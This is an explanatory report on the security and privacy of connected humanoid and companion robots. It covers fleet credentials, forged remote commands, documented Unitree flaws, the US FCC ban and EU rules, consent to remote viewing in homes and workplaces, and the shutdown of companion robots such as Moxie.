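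A tamper-evident log makes it much harder for an intruder to hide an attack or blame someone else for it, though it doesn't prevent the attack. Each entry contains a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so if an entry is changed, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. An intruder with full control of the robot could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the robot should regularly send the latest one to a separate server, where it can't be changed from the robot.

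The last protection is a local stop button that no remote command can cancel. It has to work even when an intruder controls the robot's main computer, so it should act through the separate safety controller described earlier. No one should be able to change that controller's settings over the network. A vandal can misuse the button, but only on one robot at a time and while standing next to it.

### One credential for 1,000 robots, or twenty

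Even if every robot has its own key, the service that sends commands also needs a credential, and that credential may cover the whole fleet. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots and each credential has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year. The company can use one credential for the whole fleet or divide the fleet into 20 groups of 50, each with its own credential.

| | One credential | Twenty credentials |
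|---|---|---|
| Robots exposed by one theft | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 2% | 33% |
| Average number of robots exposed per year | 20 | 20 |
| Work to check and restart them, at six minutes each | 100 hours | 5 hours |

The second row comes from 1 − 0.98²⁰, which assumes the thefts are independent. Splitting the fleet makes at least one theft much more likely and doesn't change the average number of exposed robots. It is still the better choice because the harm grows faster than the number of robots. Thirteen support staff with nothing else to do could restart 50 robots in under half an hour, but 1,000 would take them nearly eight hours. A care home can manage one evening without its robot, but if every home in the region loses its robot on the same evening, there will be no spare robots or technicians to send.

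The advantage disappears if all twenty credentials are stored on one server, because a single break-in would expose them all. Different staff should administer them on separate systems.

How the company groups its robots also matters. If it has twenty warehouses with 50 robots each and gives every warehouse its own credential, a thief who steals one credential can halt a whole warehouse. If it spreads each group across all the warehouses, the thief can halt only two or three robots at each site, but staff at twenty sites have to find and check them. Grouping by site is probably safer against an attack that spreads by short-range radio, because it keeps robots from different groups out of range of one another.

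Limiting how often the robots accept stop commands would help in either case. If they accept a stop for no more than one group every ten minutes unless two people approve, a thief with all twenty credentials would need more than three hours to reach the last group, and somebody should notice before then.

### A forged stop and a forged start

Engineers usually make machines easy to stop and hard to start, because a factory arm that starts by mistake can crush someone, while stopping it by mistake loses some production. The difference in harm between these two errors is smaller for humanoids.

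| Command | If someone forges it | If the robot rejects a genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Work halts, and robots on their feet fall if the motors lose power | The robot keeps walking towards someone |
| Start | The robot moves while people think it is safe to approach | The robot sits idle until someone fixes the problem |

Suppose an intruder commands all 1,000 robots to cut motor power while 400 of them are standing or walking. Around 400 fall over within a second or two, and each full-size robot falls with the energy of a 20 kg sack dropped from nearly three metres. If one in forty of those has a person within reach, ten people in different buildings are in danger at once, without warning.

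The remedy is to limit what a remote stop can do. Over the network, a robot should accept only a controlled stop that ends with it seated. Only someone at the robot should be able to cut its power immediately. A forged stop sent to 1,000 robots would then make them all sit down. That would be expensive and leave many meals undelivered, but it should injure few people, as long as any robot holding a person lowers that person first.

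With that limit in place, many people can safely be allowed to stop a robot, but very few should be able to start one or lift a safety lock. If an intruder re-enabled walking on the care home's robot before its knee was repaired, the knee could give way in the corridor.

An attacker can sometimes stop a robot without forging anything, by jamming the Wi-Fi. This blocks the heartbeat, and the robot responds as it would to any lost connection. Keys and signatures can't prevent jamming, so that response has to be harmless even when someone triggers it on purpose at a moment they choose.

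### The flaws in Unitree's robots

The best-documented examples of these failures involve Unitree's robots, but that doesn't show that other companies' robots are safer. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable.

The first disclosure, in spring 2025, concerned Unitree's four-legged Go1. The company had installed a cloud tunnel on it, a service that lets someone reach a device from outside its local network. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that anyone who came across a public web interface could, without logging in, see where Go1s were and watch live video from those online. If the owner hadn't changed a default password, an outsider could also take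 full control. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point.

Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for the outside company's tunnel service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. Unitree shut the service down and said that its newer models, including the humanoids, did not have the problem. By Unitree's own account, one key was enough to reach customers' robots. Makris and Finisterre couldn't tell whether Unitree had created the way in deliberately or through careless programming. US congressman John Moolenaar called it intentional, but Makris and Finisterre's evidence does not establish that.

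The second disclosure, in September 2025, did affect humanoids. A weakness in the wireless set-up of the G1 and H1, and of the four-legged Go2 and B2, let someone within Bluetooth range take complete control. *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, adds a fifth model, the R1. An intruder could infect other robots nearby and stop the owner from installing new software, which might leave the owner unable to remove the intruder remotely.

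Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, traced the access partly to encryption keys shared by every unit. They also called the G1's wider security design the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics, but the shared keys undermined it.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree about the wireless flaw in May 2025. They say that they made little progress and that the company stopped answering in July, so they published in September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. In February 2026, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey comparing six robot platforms, still described Unitree's record as one of serious flaws affecting its entire fleet.

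More flaws in the G1 became public in August 2026, and Unitree handled at least part of the problem better. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that a researcher named Laflamme spread an attack from one G1 to another, though only with two robots in the same room. How far it would spread through a warehouse is unknown. Unitree's cloud service had also let unauthorised accounts recover key material, a flaw the company fixed within about two months. But SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reports that no software fix for the robots themselves had been confirmed as of 27 August.

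Until there is one, owners have to protect themselves. After the 2025 disclosure, Mayoral-Vilches advised switching off Bluetooth and putting the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. Recorded Future recommends having a plan for taking the whole fleet offline and working out beforehand what the downtime would cost.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, added foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment it treats as a security risk. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and equipment on the list can't get it. New foreign humanoid models therefore can't enter the US market unless the Department of War approves them.

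The decision followed a determination by a group of government agencies, which feared that hostile actors could use the robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots" (quoted in FCC, 2026). The agencies also objected to depending on foreign suppliers. According to National Law Review, their evidence included the 2025 Unitree disclosures and the thousands of exposed home robots.

The rule covers robots that move over the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) with their dock, and have sensors, a network connection and controlling software. It includes robot vacuums but not fixed factory arms or medical devices. It probably doesn't cover Realbotix's desktop companion either, because it can't move around. A robot is "foreign-produced" unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and more than 65 percent of its component costs are domestic, according to Sidley's *FCC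 Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. The maker's nationality doesn't matter, so the rule covers humanoids that an American company builds abroad, and it might cover those built in California with Chinese motors.

Under the decision, people can keep using robots they already own, shops can keep selling models the FCC authorised earlier, and the federal government can buy any robots it likes, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The Unitree G1 is therefore still on sale. This is a strange result for a security measure, because the G1 has publicly documented flaws and the rule blocks a successor that might fix them.

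Under FCC rules from December 2025, manufacturers can't modify equipment on the Covered List, even if the FCC authorised it before the listing. Sidley points out that this would have ruled out even security patches. On the same day as the listing, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allowed software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, at least until 1 January 2029. The FCC has already extended similar waivers for drones and routers once. If it doesn't extend this one, a robot bought in late 2026 and kept for five years would go almost three years without security updates.

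The waiver doesn't cover hardware changes. If the best way to give an old model separate keys is to add a new security chip, its maker needs individual permission. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC granted Intel the first such permission for robots in October 2026, for automated vehicles in Intel's own factories. The permission lasts a year, and the nature of the changes is confidential.

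Supporters of the ban argue that the manufacturer itself may be the danger. Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026) lists withheld updates, remote deactivation and commandeered robots among the risks, and says that storing the data in the United States would address none of them. Robert Little, a robotics adviser quoted in Demaitre's *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (2026), thinks the government acted against more than one company because the Chinese state has authority over all companies operating in China.

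The best argument for the ban is that signatures and separate keys keep outsiders off the channel but don't stop a manufacturer from misusing its own private key, or a government from ordering it to do so. Of the seven protections, only the local stop would clearly still work in either case.

But the place of production is a crude test of that danger. A robot made in America would pass even if its whole fleet shared one key, while a well-secured Korean or German robot would need an exemption. National Law Review expects exemptions to depend more on commitments to manufacture in the United States than on a technical audit. Applicants have until 1 January 2028. By late October 2026, seven robot companies had approval, including the makers of a floor cleaner and of warehouse vehicles, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Companies that rely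 heavily on Chinese suppliers are very unlikely to get approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

The FCC's limits also worry American manufacturers. Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms* reports that many of them use Chinese parts or assemble abroad. Andrew Kang, who runs a robot-investment company, told Semafor that the limits are almost impossible to deal with in the short term. In Demaitre's article, industry adviser Georg Stieler warned that start-ups and researchers would lose access to future cheap Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. The Foundation for American Innovation considers the researchers' concerns unfounded, because a company or institution can still import up to 4,000 units of a model for testing. But the FCC has proposed cutting that to 40, and the foundation supports the cut.

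Others welcomed the ban, including Evan Beard of Standard Bots, an American maker of robot arms, who said his company had advocated such action. China's foreign ministry called it protectionism that would hurt American companies and consumers, according to Chan (2026) in *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Unitree warned investors that future models might not reach the US market but stressed that its main existing products remained authorised, according to Ma (2026) in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*.

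That authorisation may not be permanent. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a week before the robot decision, the FCC proposed stopping imports of some foreign military-grade drones it had already approved. If it did the same with humanoids, the robots already in American buildings would keep working, but their manufacturer would have less reason to keep updating them.

### The EU's reporting deadlines

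The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to connected products wherever they are made. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month after the second. These duties also cover robots already on the market when the law took effect.

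The reporting duty would probably not have forced Unitree to act sooner in 2025. It applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, and researchers testing their own robots are not malicious actors. The Act's main requirements are more relevant to that case. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix known vulnerabilities without delay, have a policy for handling reports of them, and normally provide security updates for at least five years.

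The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk. In a care home, the nurse on duty would need to know whether to seat the robot, switch off its Bluetooth or keep residents away from it.

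## Consent to monitoring and to remote viewing in homes and workplaces

Support staff can learn that a robot's knee is overheating without seeing the corridor where the robot is. If the robot also sends pictures, everyone in them has an interest in who is watching, and most of those people have never agreed to be watched.

### An alert with a camera clip

If the care home's robot sends only its joint temperatures, a message covering 29 motors, with two temperatures per motor and two bytes per reading, is 116 bytes. A ten-second video at 2 megabits per second is 2.5 million bytes, more than 20,000 times as much.

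The clip from 19:40 would include details that don't help the engineer diagnose the robot's knee. It would show an elderly man tugging at the robot's arm, the carer who leads him away, the names on the bedroom doors and perhaps another resident through an open door. If the clip has sound, the engineer would also hear what the carer says to the man.

| What the support desk wants to know | Data that would answer it | Does it need a picture? |
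|---|---|---|
| Is the knee failing? | Temperature, torque, joint angles | No |
| Is the robot sitting down? | Joint angles and the inertial sensor | No |
| Is anyone within reach? | A count of people, which the robot works out itself | Usually not |
| Why did it fall? | Joint data and the last few seconds of video | Often |
| Can someone drive it to its dock? | A live view | Yes |

Boston Dynamics makes a similar distinction with its four-legged robot, Spot. The performance metrics described earlier record events such as falls and lost connections. The company says its service logs, which it uses to investigate problems, contain raw sensor data and details of how the robot interpreted that data. The raw data may show mostly pipes and pumps at an industrial site, but the same kind of log from a humanoid in a flat would include the family.

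Even data from a robot's joints can reveal something about the people it helps. If the load on a robot's arms rises at three o'clock every morning in room 12, the resident probably needs help getting up at night. Leaving out the pictures removes most of the intrusion, but the manufacturer still has to decide how much past data it needs and who may read it.

### When a 1X employee can look through NEO

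1X sells remote viewing as part of its home humanoid, NEO. Owners can book a 1X employee to drive the robot through an unfamiliar chore. The employee works in the United States, wears a virtual-reality headset and looks through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at roughly an adult's eye level. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* identifies the headset as a Quest 3. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the employee can also hear what the robot hears.

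SMARTmania reports that the employee can connect only after the owner has scheduled the session and then let them in, by voice or on a phone. The light rings at NEO's ears change colour while the employee is connected.

1X also promises to blur people in the picture, and it lets owners mark places such as a bedroom or bathroom as off limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring a person leaves letters on the table readable. It also doesn't disguise voices. If the robot does the blurring, the clear picture never leaves the house, but if a server does it, 1X receives the clear picture first.

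Descriptions of the no-go zones differ. According to SMARTmania, the robot doesn't enter them at all, so it can't clean a protected bathroom even when working by itself. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* describes them as places where the operator can't send the robot, which might still allow it to clean there alone. Under either rule, a robot in the hall could see into the bedroom through an open door.

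SMARTmania reports that owners can also drive NEO themselves from anywhere in the world with the app and a headset. A man on a business trip could walk the robot around the flat while his wife or a cleaner is there. Because the owner approves the sessions and sets the zones, these controls protect the household much better from 1X's staff than from the owner.

The more help NEO needs, the more often a stranger will be watching. BGR thinks the robot probably can't handle tasks longer than about 30 seconds on its own. In an early press trial, a person in a headset controlled every movement, and fetching a bottle of water from the fridge still took more than a minute. 1X expects to need its experts less over time. In January 2026 it presented an AI model that generates a short video of a task and converts it into movements, but the model takes twelve seconds to compute five seconds of movement.

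### Refusing to share, and what the buyer has signed

An owner can let a remote operator see inside the home without wanting 1X to keep the recordings and train its AI on them. When the company opened pre-orders in October 2025, its statements on training data seemed inconsistent. Chief executive Bernt Børnich made sharing data sound compulsory when he told the Wall Street Journal that buyers accept a "social contract" and added, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) reports that 1X's FAQ let owners opt out and promised that the company would neither sell the data nor use them to build a profile of the owner.

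SMARTmania's 2026 account supports the milder version. It reports that NEO works without data sharing, and that the owner can forbid 1X at any time to use the data to improve the robot. Even after the owner opts out, NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task by itself, though the servers aren't supposed to store the data.

Opting out may also come too late for data 1X has already used, although it can keep later data out of the model. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, the effect is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

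The documents that buyers accept cover much less than these promises. Anyone who pre-orders confirms that they have read and consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025). The policy, dated the day before the launch, is about the company's website. It covers contact details, payments, cookies and job applications but doesn't mention the robot's cameras, microphones, joint readings or remote operators. It also states that 1X doesn't knowingly collect information from children, although a robot in a family kitchen would collect such information every day.

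People who have paid the $200 deposit have consented to a policy that doesn't cover the robot. The later terms of sale may cover it. Until buyers see those terms, the blurring, the no-go zones and the opt-out are promises made in interviews and on web pages. A buyer who checks the terms for a suspension clause can also check whether they include these promises.

Paying customers have hardly tested these promises. 1X started production in Hayward, California, at the end of April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the first robots went to internal testing, including in homes, before any customer deliveries. SMARTmania adds that employees had priority for robots from the first weeks. The first households to live with NEO have therefore included those of 1X staff, who may find it awkward to refuse their employer's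 cameras.

People who consent to recording also don't control who sees the pictures later. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum photographed testers' homes, with the testers' agreement, to collect data for AI training. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, and some pictures, including one of a woman on a toilet, ended up in closed social media groups. iRobot and the labelling company both said that the sharing broke their contracts.

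TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 people who answered, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, and 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. Only 48 were happy for the robot to train there, even though the respondents were self-selected readers of a technology site.

### What the Unitree G1 sent

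NEO's owners at least know that someone may be watching. The dispute over Unitree's G1 concerns data that the robot sent without telling anyone.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took a G1 apart, extracted its complete file system, reverse-engineered part of its encryption and monitored its network traffic while it ran. The robot kept connections open to outside servers and sent them detailed information about its state. The study lists audio, visual, spatial and motor data, and found that the user had not explicitly consented and was not notified.

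The reported data rates were 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second. If the robot sustained both for an hour, the total would be

(1.03 + 0.39) × 3,600 ÷ 8 ≈ 640 megabytes, or 0.64 GB

That is enough for low-quality compressed video, but also for a lot of data without pictures. Each of the G1's 29 motors returns eight readings. At four bytes per reading, a full set takes 928 bytes, so the same connections could carry about 190 sets every second. The volume of traffic therefore can't show whether the robot was sending pictures of a room or very detailed records of its own joints.

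Mayoral-Vilches concludes that a humanoid can act as a "trojan horse" that covertly collects data about its surroundings. Unitree has denied the accusation. Researchers could probably settle the disagreement by recording the data just before the robot encrypts them, first with the cameras and microphones working and then with them unplugged. Any data missing from the second recording came from those sensors.

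Users can't consent to a connection they haven't been told about, even if it carries only motor temperatures. A company with a good reason to collect those temperatures could explain it in two sentences during set-up.

### Who can agree for whom

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. McGee lists household members and children among those a home robot records, and the buyer can't consent for them by signing.

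The GDPR doesn't apply to what private individuals do purely within their own household, so it may not cover a householder who looks through the robot's cameras from work. It does apply to the company that supplies the service. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the previous data protection law, that a Czech homeowner couldn't rely on the household exemption because his security camera also filmed the public footpath. A robot that opens the front door to guests could also film a public footpath.

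Other adults in the home should be able to refuse for themselves. If a woman schedules a session for Tuesday afternoon and only her husband is at home, the robot should ask him before the operator connects. Her approval in the app shows only that she agrees to someone seeing the flat. A cleaner or carer employed by the couple would find it harder to refuse, because they would be refusing their employer.

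Visitors are usually the last to learn that someone is watching through a robot. 1X lists preparing for a dinner party among the jobs its experts could do, so guests could arrive while a stranger is still looking through the robot. A guest who walks past a robot with coloured ears hasn't agreed to be watched. The simplest rule is to pause the session when the doorbell rings and resume it only if the guests say they don't mind. Otherwise, the robot can finish its chores after they leave.

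Some laws protect visitors' facial data. According to TechRadar, Sony couldn't sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because the dog's face recognition conflicted with the state's biometric privacy law. A robot designed to greet family members by name may have to scan every face at the door to identify them.

Parents normally decide for young children. When an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation if the child is under 16, though countries may lower that age to 13. But a parent's consent shouldn't be enough on its own. A twelve-year-old can understand that a stranger may look through the robot's cameras, and can reasonably want it out of the bedroom. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined a local school board for using face recognition to register 22 pupils' attendance. The families had agreed, but the authority held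 that their consent wasn't valid because the pupils depended on the school.

A care home resident with dementia may understand in the morning that a person can see through the robot and have forgotten by supper, so a consent form signed on moving-in day is of little use. In most countries, a relative can consent for the resident only with legal authority to make that kind of decision. Even then, if the resident turns away from the robot or hangs a cardigan over its head, staff should treat that as a refusal and end the viewing. The home should also keep remote viewing out of bedrooms and bathrooms, even with signed consent.

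### Why an employee's consent is weak

Employees may fear the consequences of refusing consent to a robot's cameras. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, and European data protection authorities accept an employee's consent only in exceptional cases, where refusing has no bad consequences. This condition is hard to meet in a shared workspace such as a warehouse aisle. If one of six workers there refuses, the employer has to switch off the robot's camera or move the worker, and the others will know why.

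An employer can break the law by asking staff to consent to data processing that rests on other legal grounds. In 2019, Greece's data protection authority fined PwC Business Solutions €150,000, partly because it had asked for such consent and given staff the false impression that they had a choice.

The GDPR offers other grounds, and each fits some kinds of robot data better than others:

| Legal ground | Where it could apply | Where it runs out |
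|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests | Fault codes, joint temperatures, a short clip after a fall | When a less intrusive method would work, or the worker's interests weigh more |
| Legal obligation | Records that a law specifically requires the employer to keep | Data the manufacturer would merely like to have |
| Contract with the person | Data needed to pay the worker or plan shifts | Robot maintenance, because that contract is with the employer |
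| Vital interests | Opening the camera when someone may be trapped under the robot | Routine repairs |

Most robot monitoring at work will have to rest on legitimate interests. The employer has to identify a real purpose, show that the data are necessary for it, and weigh that purpose against the effect on the people recorded. Collecting joint temperatures should meet these requirements easily. A permanent video feed to the support desk probably fails the necessity test, because support staff can diagnose most joint faults without it. It is less clear whether a clip of the ten seconds before a fall would be justified, but the employer could defend it more easily if the robot blurred the people before sending it and support staff deleted it after the repair.

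A legal ground for using recordings for one purpose doesn't cover other purposes. Suppose a warehouse keeps video clips to find out why its robots drop boxes, and a manager notices that the clips also show how fast each person loads the conveyor. Using them to rank staff would be a new purpose that needs its own justification. The same applies if the manufacturer wants the clips to train its AI. It would be deciding for itself how to use the data, so it would be legally responsible for that use and couldn't simply rely on the employer's justification.

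Workers have several rights even when they haven't consented to monitoring. The employer must tell them what the robot records, why, who receives the data and how long it is kept, and they can object to processing based on legitimate interests. These rights matter more now that the EU has dropped the AI Act's duty to inform workers about humanoids that are high-risk only because they are machines. The employer will often have to assess the privacy risks in writing before the robot arrives. EU countries can add their own workplace rules. In Germany, a works council has a right to negotiate over technology that can monitor staff, and the resulting collective agreement probably protects a warehouse worker better than a personal consent form would.

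In the United States, the answer depends on the state. TechRadar counted only 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025.

### Four separate permissions

A single "I agree" button can't distinguish between a hot knee and a stranger in the kitchen. A home robot should ask about these uses one at a time:

| Permission | What it covers | Who decides | Setting on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault data | Fault codes, temperatures, battery, posture | The buyer, after an explanation | Urgent alerts on, detailed history off |
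| Images | A picture or clip attached to an alert | The adults who live there | Off |
| Remote driving | Live picture, sound and control | The people at home, for each session | Off |
| Training use | Keeping recordings to improve the software | Everyone recorded | Off |

Refusing one of these permissions should not affect the others. A family that doesn't want its kitchen in a training set should still be able to get help with the dishwasher, and 1X's opt-out seems to allow that. In a workplace, the employer decides on the first two permissions under one of the other legal grounds, after consulting staff. Driving sessions need at least a warning to everyone nearby, and training use should stay off unless the manufacturer can justify it separately.

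The company should also delete recordings quickly, so that they cannot later be subpoenaed, seized under a search warrant or taken by an intruder. McGee warns that data a user thinks of as private may be exposed in these ways.

When a person is looking through a robot's cameras, the robot should say so, repeat this when someone new comes in, and keep on a light that is visible from behind. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, people were partly controlling them remotely, and Elon Musk didn't mention it on stage. NEO's coloured rings are an improvement, but they also show other things, such as the battery level, so a guest may not know what a change of colour means.

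A warning light for remote viewing is harder to build on a humanoid robot than on a laptop. On a laptop, the manufacturer can wire the light to the camera's power supply, so that one can't be on without the other. A humanoid's cameras are on whenever it walks, so a light wired this way would be on whether or not anyone was watching remotely. One solution would be to send all live video for remote viewers through a separate chip and wire the light to that chip. An intruder who took over the robot's main software then couldn't watch with the light off.

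**A log the user can read.** An entry might look like this:

> On Tuesday from 14:05 to 14:31, operator 212 drove the robot in the kitchen to load the dishwasher. The operator saw live video with people blurred and heard live sound. Anna approved the session by voice. No recording was kept.

A number is enough to identify the operator in the log. An opinion piece in The Robot Report urging 1X to concentrate on remote operation argues that the company should protect its operators' anonymity. A number does that and still lets the company trace a complaint. The log should also include sessions in which the owner operated the robot. A controlling partner could use a list of who was at home and when to monitor the household, so entries should contain no pictures and no record of visitors.

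### Opening the camera in an emergency

If a robot has fallen and its sensors indicate a person underneath, there may be nobody who can give permission for remote viewing. The support desk should still be able to view the scene immediately. Under the GDPR, protecting someone's life is a separate legal ground, so this doesn't require consent.

The trigger for opening a camera has to be narrow because most alerts are false. If every alert opened one, staff at the desk in the earlier example of 200 robots would look into about 32 homes or corridors a day unnecessarily. Smoke, a cry for help or a person trapped against the robot should qualify, but not an overheating knee on a seated robot.

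Even in an emergency, the desk should first speak through the robot and ask whether anyone needs help. If someone says they are fine, the camera stays off. If nobody answers, the engineer gets a live picture from that one robot for five minutes, with the light on and the spoken announcement running, and needs a colleague's approval to continue. The engineer can see and speak but can't drive the robot, except to move it off someone. The company tells the household the same day, has a second person review the decision, and never uses the footage for training.

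The emergency exception doesn't cover a missed payment, a lost key or a relative who hasn't heard from someone since lunch. The relative can ask the desk to ring the doorbell contact, a neighbour or the emergency services. A police request should go through the legal process for searches, because otherwise police could use the exception to search a home without a warrant.

### Does refusing make the robot less safe?

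Manufacturers can object that every refusal costs safety. They are partly right, and how far depends on what the person refuses.

Refusing to share fault data has the clearest drawback. The robot still runs its own checks and can still sit down when its knee overheats, but nobody at the support desk would notice a knee that runs slightly warm four evenings in a row. A worn joint can endanger visitors as well as the owner who refused. A manufacturer could therefore fairly make a small set of urgent fault messages a condition of using the robot. It should then describe them as a condition, because calling them a choice would repeat the mistake the Greek authority punished.

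Owners who refuse to share fault data put other owners at less risk than it might seem. Suppose 40 robots in a fleet of 500 have the same faulty bearing and a fifth of owners share no fault data. The manufacturer would still see about 32 of the 40, enough to recognise a bad batch and warn the remaining owners by serial number. Rare faults are harder to detect. If only two robots are affected, the manufacturer has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one but only a 64 percent chance of seeing both, and a single overheated knee looks like an isolated failure. The calculation also assumes that refusals are spread evenly. If every care home refused, the manufacturer could miss any fault caused by conditions there, such as walking on carpet or carrying meal trays.

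Refusing pictures matters less when the robot has a mechanical fault than when it makes a mistake, such as delivering a tray to the wrong room. Without pictures, the desk would have to phone someone on site to find out what happened, which takes longer and fails if nobody is there. In the EU, refusing the live view may also rule out some remote help, because the Machinery Regulation requires a remote supervisor to be able to see the robot. A household that refuses needs somebody nearby who can press the button.

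The safety argument for recording people is weakest when the recordings are used as training data, because refusing doesn't make a person's own robot immediately more likely to fall. The recordings are still valuable, since real homes are more varied than any laboratory and better-trained robots may well be safer in a few years. The company can pay volunteers for them, as other companies pay people to test products, without making anyone's safety depend on agreeing to be recorded.

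Forcing people to accept all monitoring or none can also make robots less safe. The engineer who blocked his vacuum cleaner's telemetry later ran it offline on his own software. An owner given the same all-or-nothing choice may take a humanoid offline too, which would stop its alerts and security updates as well as the camera feed. Others will put tape over the lenses, making it unsafe for the robot to walk near stairs.

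## Companion and care robots: people who depend on them, and the robot's own welfare

People can carry boxes while a warehouse robot is out of service, but a companion robot is harder to replace because its user may be attached to that particular machine. Some companion robots also call for help when the user falls or stops answering, so switching one off can leave the user lonely and unprotected.

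### How Moxie's service ended

Embodied made Moxie, a $799 robot with a large, expressive face, for children aged 5 to 10. It told jokes, set puzzles and talked with children about their interests and feelings. All of this required a constant connection to AI software in the cloud, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). In early December 2024, after an investor pulled out of a funding round at the last minute, Embodied told customers that it was closing, that their robots would probably stop working within days and that it could not offer refunds.

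AppleInsider reported that Moxie would not have a standby mode with limited functions. Stories of parents breaking the news to their children spread on TikTok, and AppleInsider included one reaction that compared the loss to a death in the family.

Adults said goodbye to their robots too. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes an owner named Heather, who asked Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after Embodied turned it off. The robot answered that this would be nice because they could "keep chatting and have fun together", but it could not chat without the cloud. Nobody seems to have given the conversation software accurate information about the closure, so its reply was a comforting promise that Embodied couldn't keep.

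Former members of Embodied's technical team then developed OpenMoxie, a program that runs on the owner's computer and replaces the cloud servers. The company hoped it would preserve Moxie's "basic functionality", according to Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots*. Embodied's letter to customers, *OpenMoxie Release*, set a new deadline of 30 January for closing the servers. By then, each family had to install a software update on the robot and set up OpenMoxie at home. Embodied had no support staff left, so it referred people to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video.

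Families therefore had weeks rather than days, but many children had presumably said their goodbyes by then. A family that put the robot away in a cupboard in December could have missed the update. OpenMoxie existed only because former staff were willing to write it after the money ran out. Aaron's *What Happens When Robots Die?* uses the case to argue for end-of-life standards for robots. One useful standard would require the manufacturer to deposit a working local server with a third party before it sells the first robot, while it can still pay its engineers.

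In 2019 Jibo, an earlier tabletop robot for the home, told its owners aloud that its servers would soon close. A spoken announcement reaches everyone in the room. That helps an adult who lives alone and never reads email, but it is a poor way to tell a five-year-old. A parent who learns by email, as Heather did about Moxie, can choose when and how to tell the child.

### A robot that seems to die

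People often talk about the end of a robot as a death. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) cites an analysis of Twitter posts about dead celebrities, dead cats and discontinued robots, including the home robots Jibo and Kuri. People often used similar language for all three, and most posts about the robots addressed them as "you" or called them "he" or "she". In interviews with other researchers, owners described repairs as "treatment" and "hospitalization". Some companies now send owners constant updates while a robot is being repaired, and offer a funeral if the repair fails.

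Oberlender and Erel tested whether the way a robot switches off matters. Forty students each sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned in and nodded as if it were interested. A researcher then asked each student to press the arm's power switch. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm folded slowly in on itself before the motors went off.

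Of the 20 students who saw the collapse, 17 described it in negative terms, such as "dying". Only three of the 20 who saw the arm fold did so, and most of the others said it had gone to sleep or returned to its place. The difference is too large to dismiss, but the students had a single short encounter with a machine that doesn't look like a person, and the researchers asked for their reactions straight afterwards. The results can't show how someone feels after a year with a companion robot.

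A two-legged robot has to sit down before its motors switch off, which should upset people less than seeing it collapse. But sitting down could also mislead residents, who may think the robot is asleep and try to wake it.

### What makes a care robot call someone

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a talking companion for older adults. The New York State Office for the Aging gives it free to eligible residents, and Hoodline (2026) reports that users can contact carers or other trusted people through it when something seems wrong. Fortune (2023) describes a user who fell in her TV room and called out. ElliQ heard her and dialled her neighbour, then her daughter in another state. The user was shaken but unhurt.

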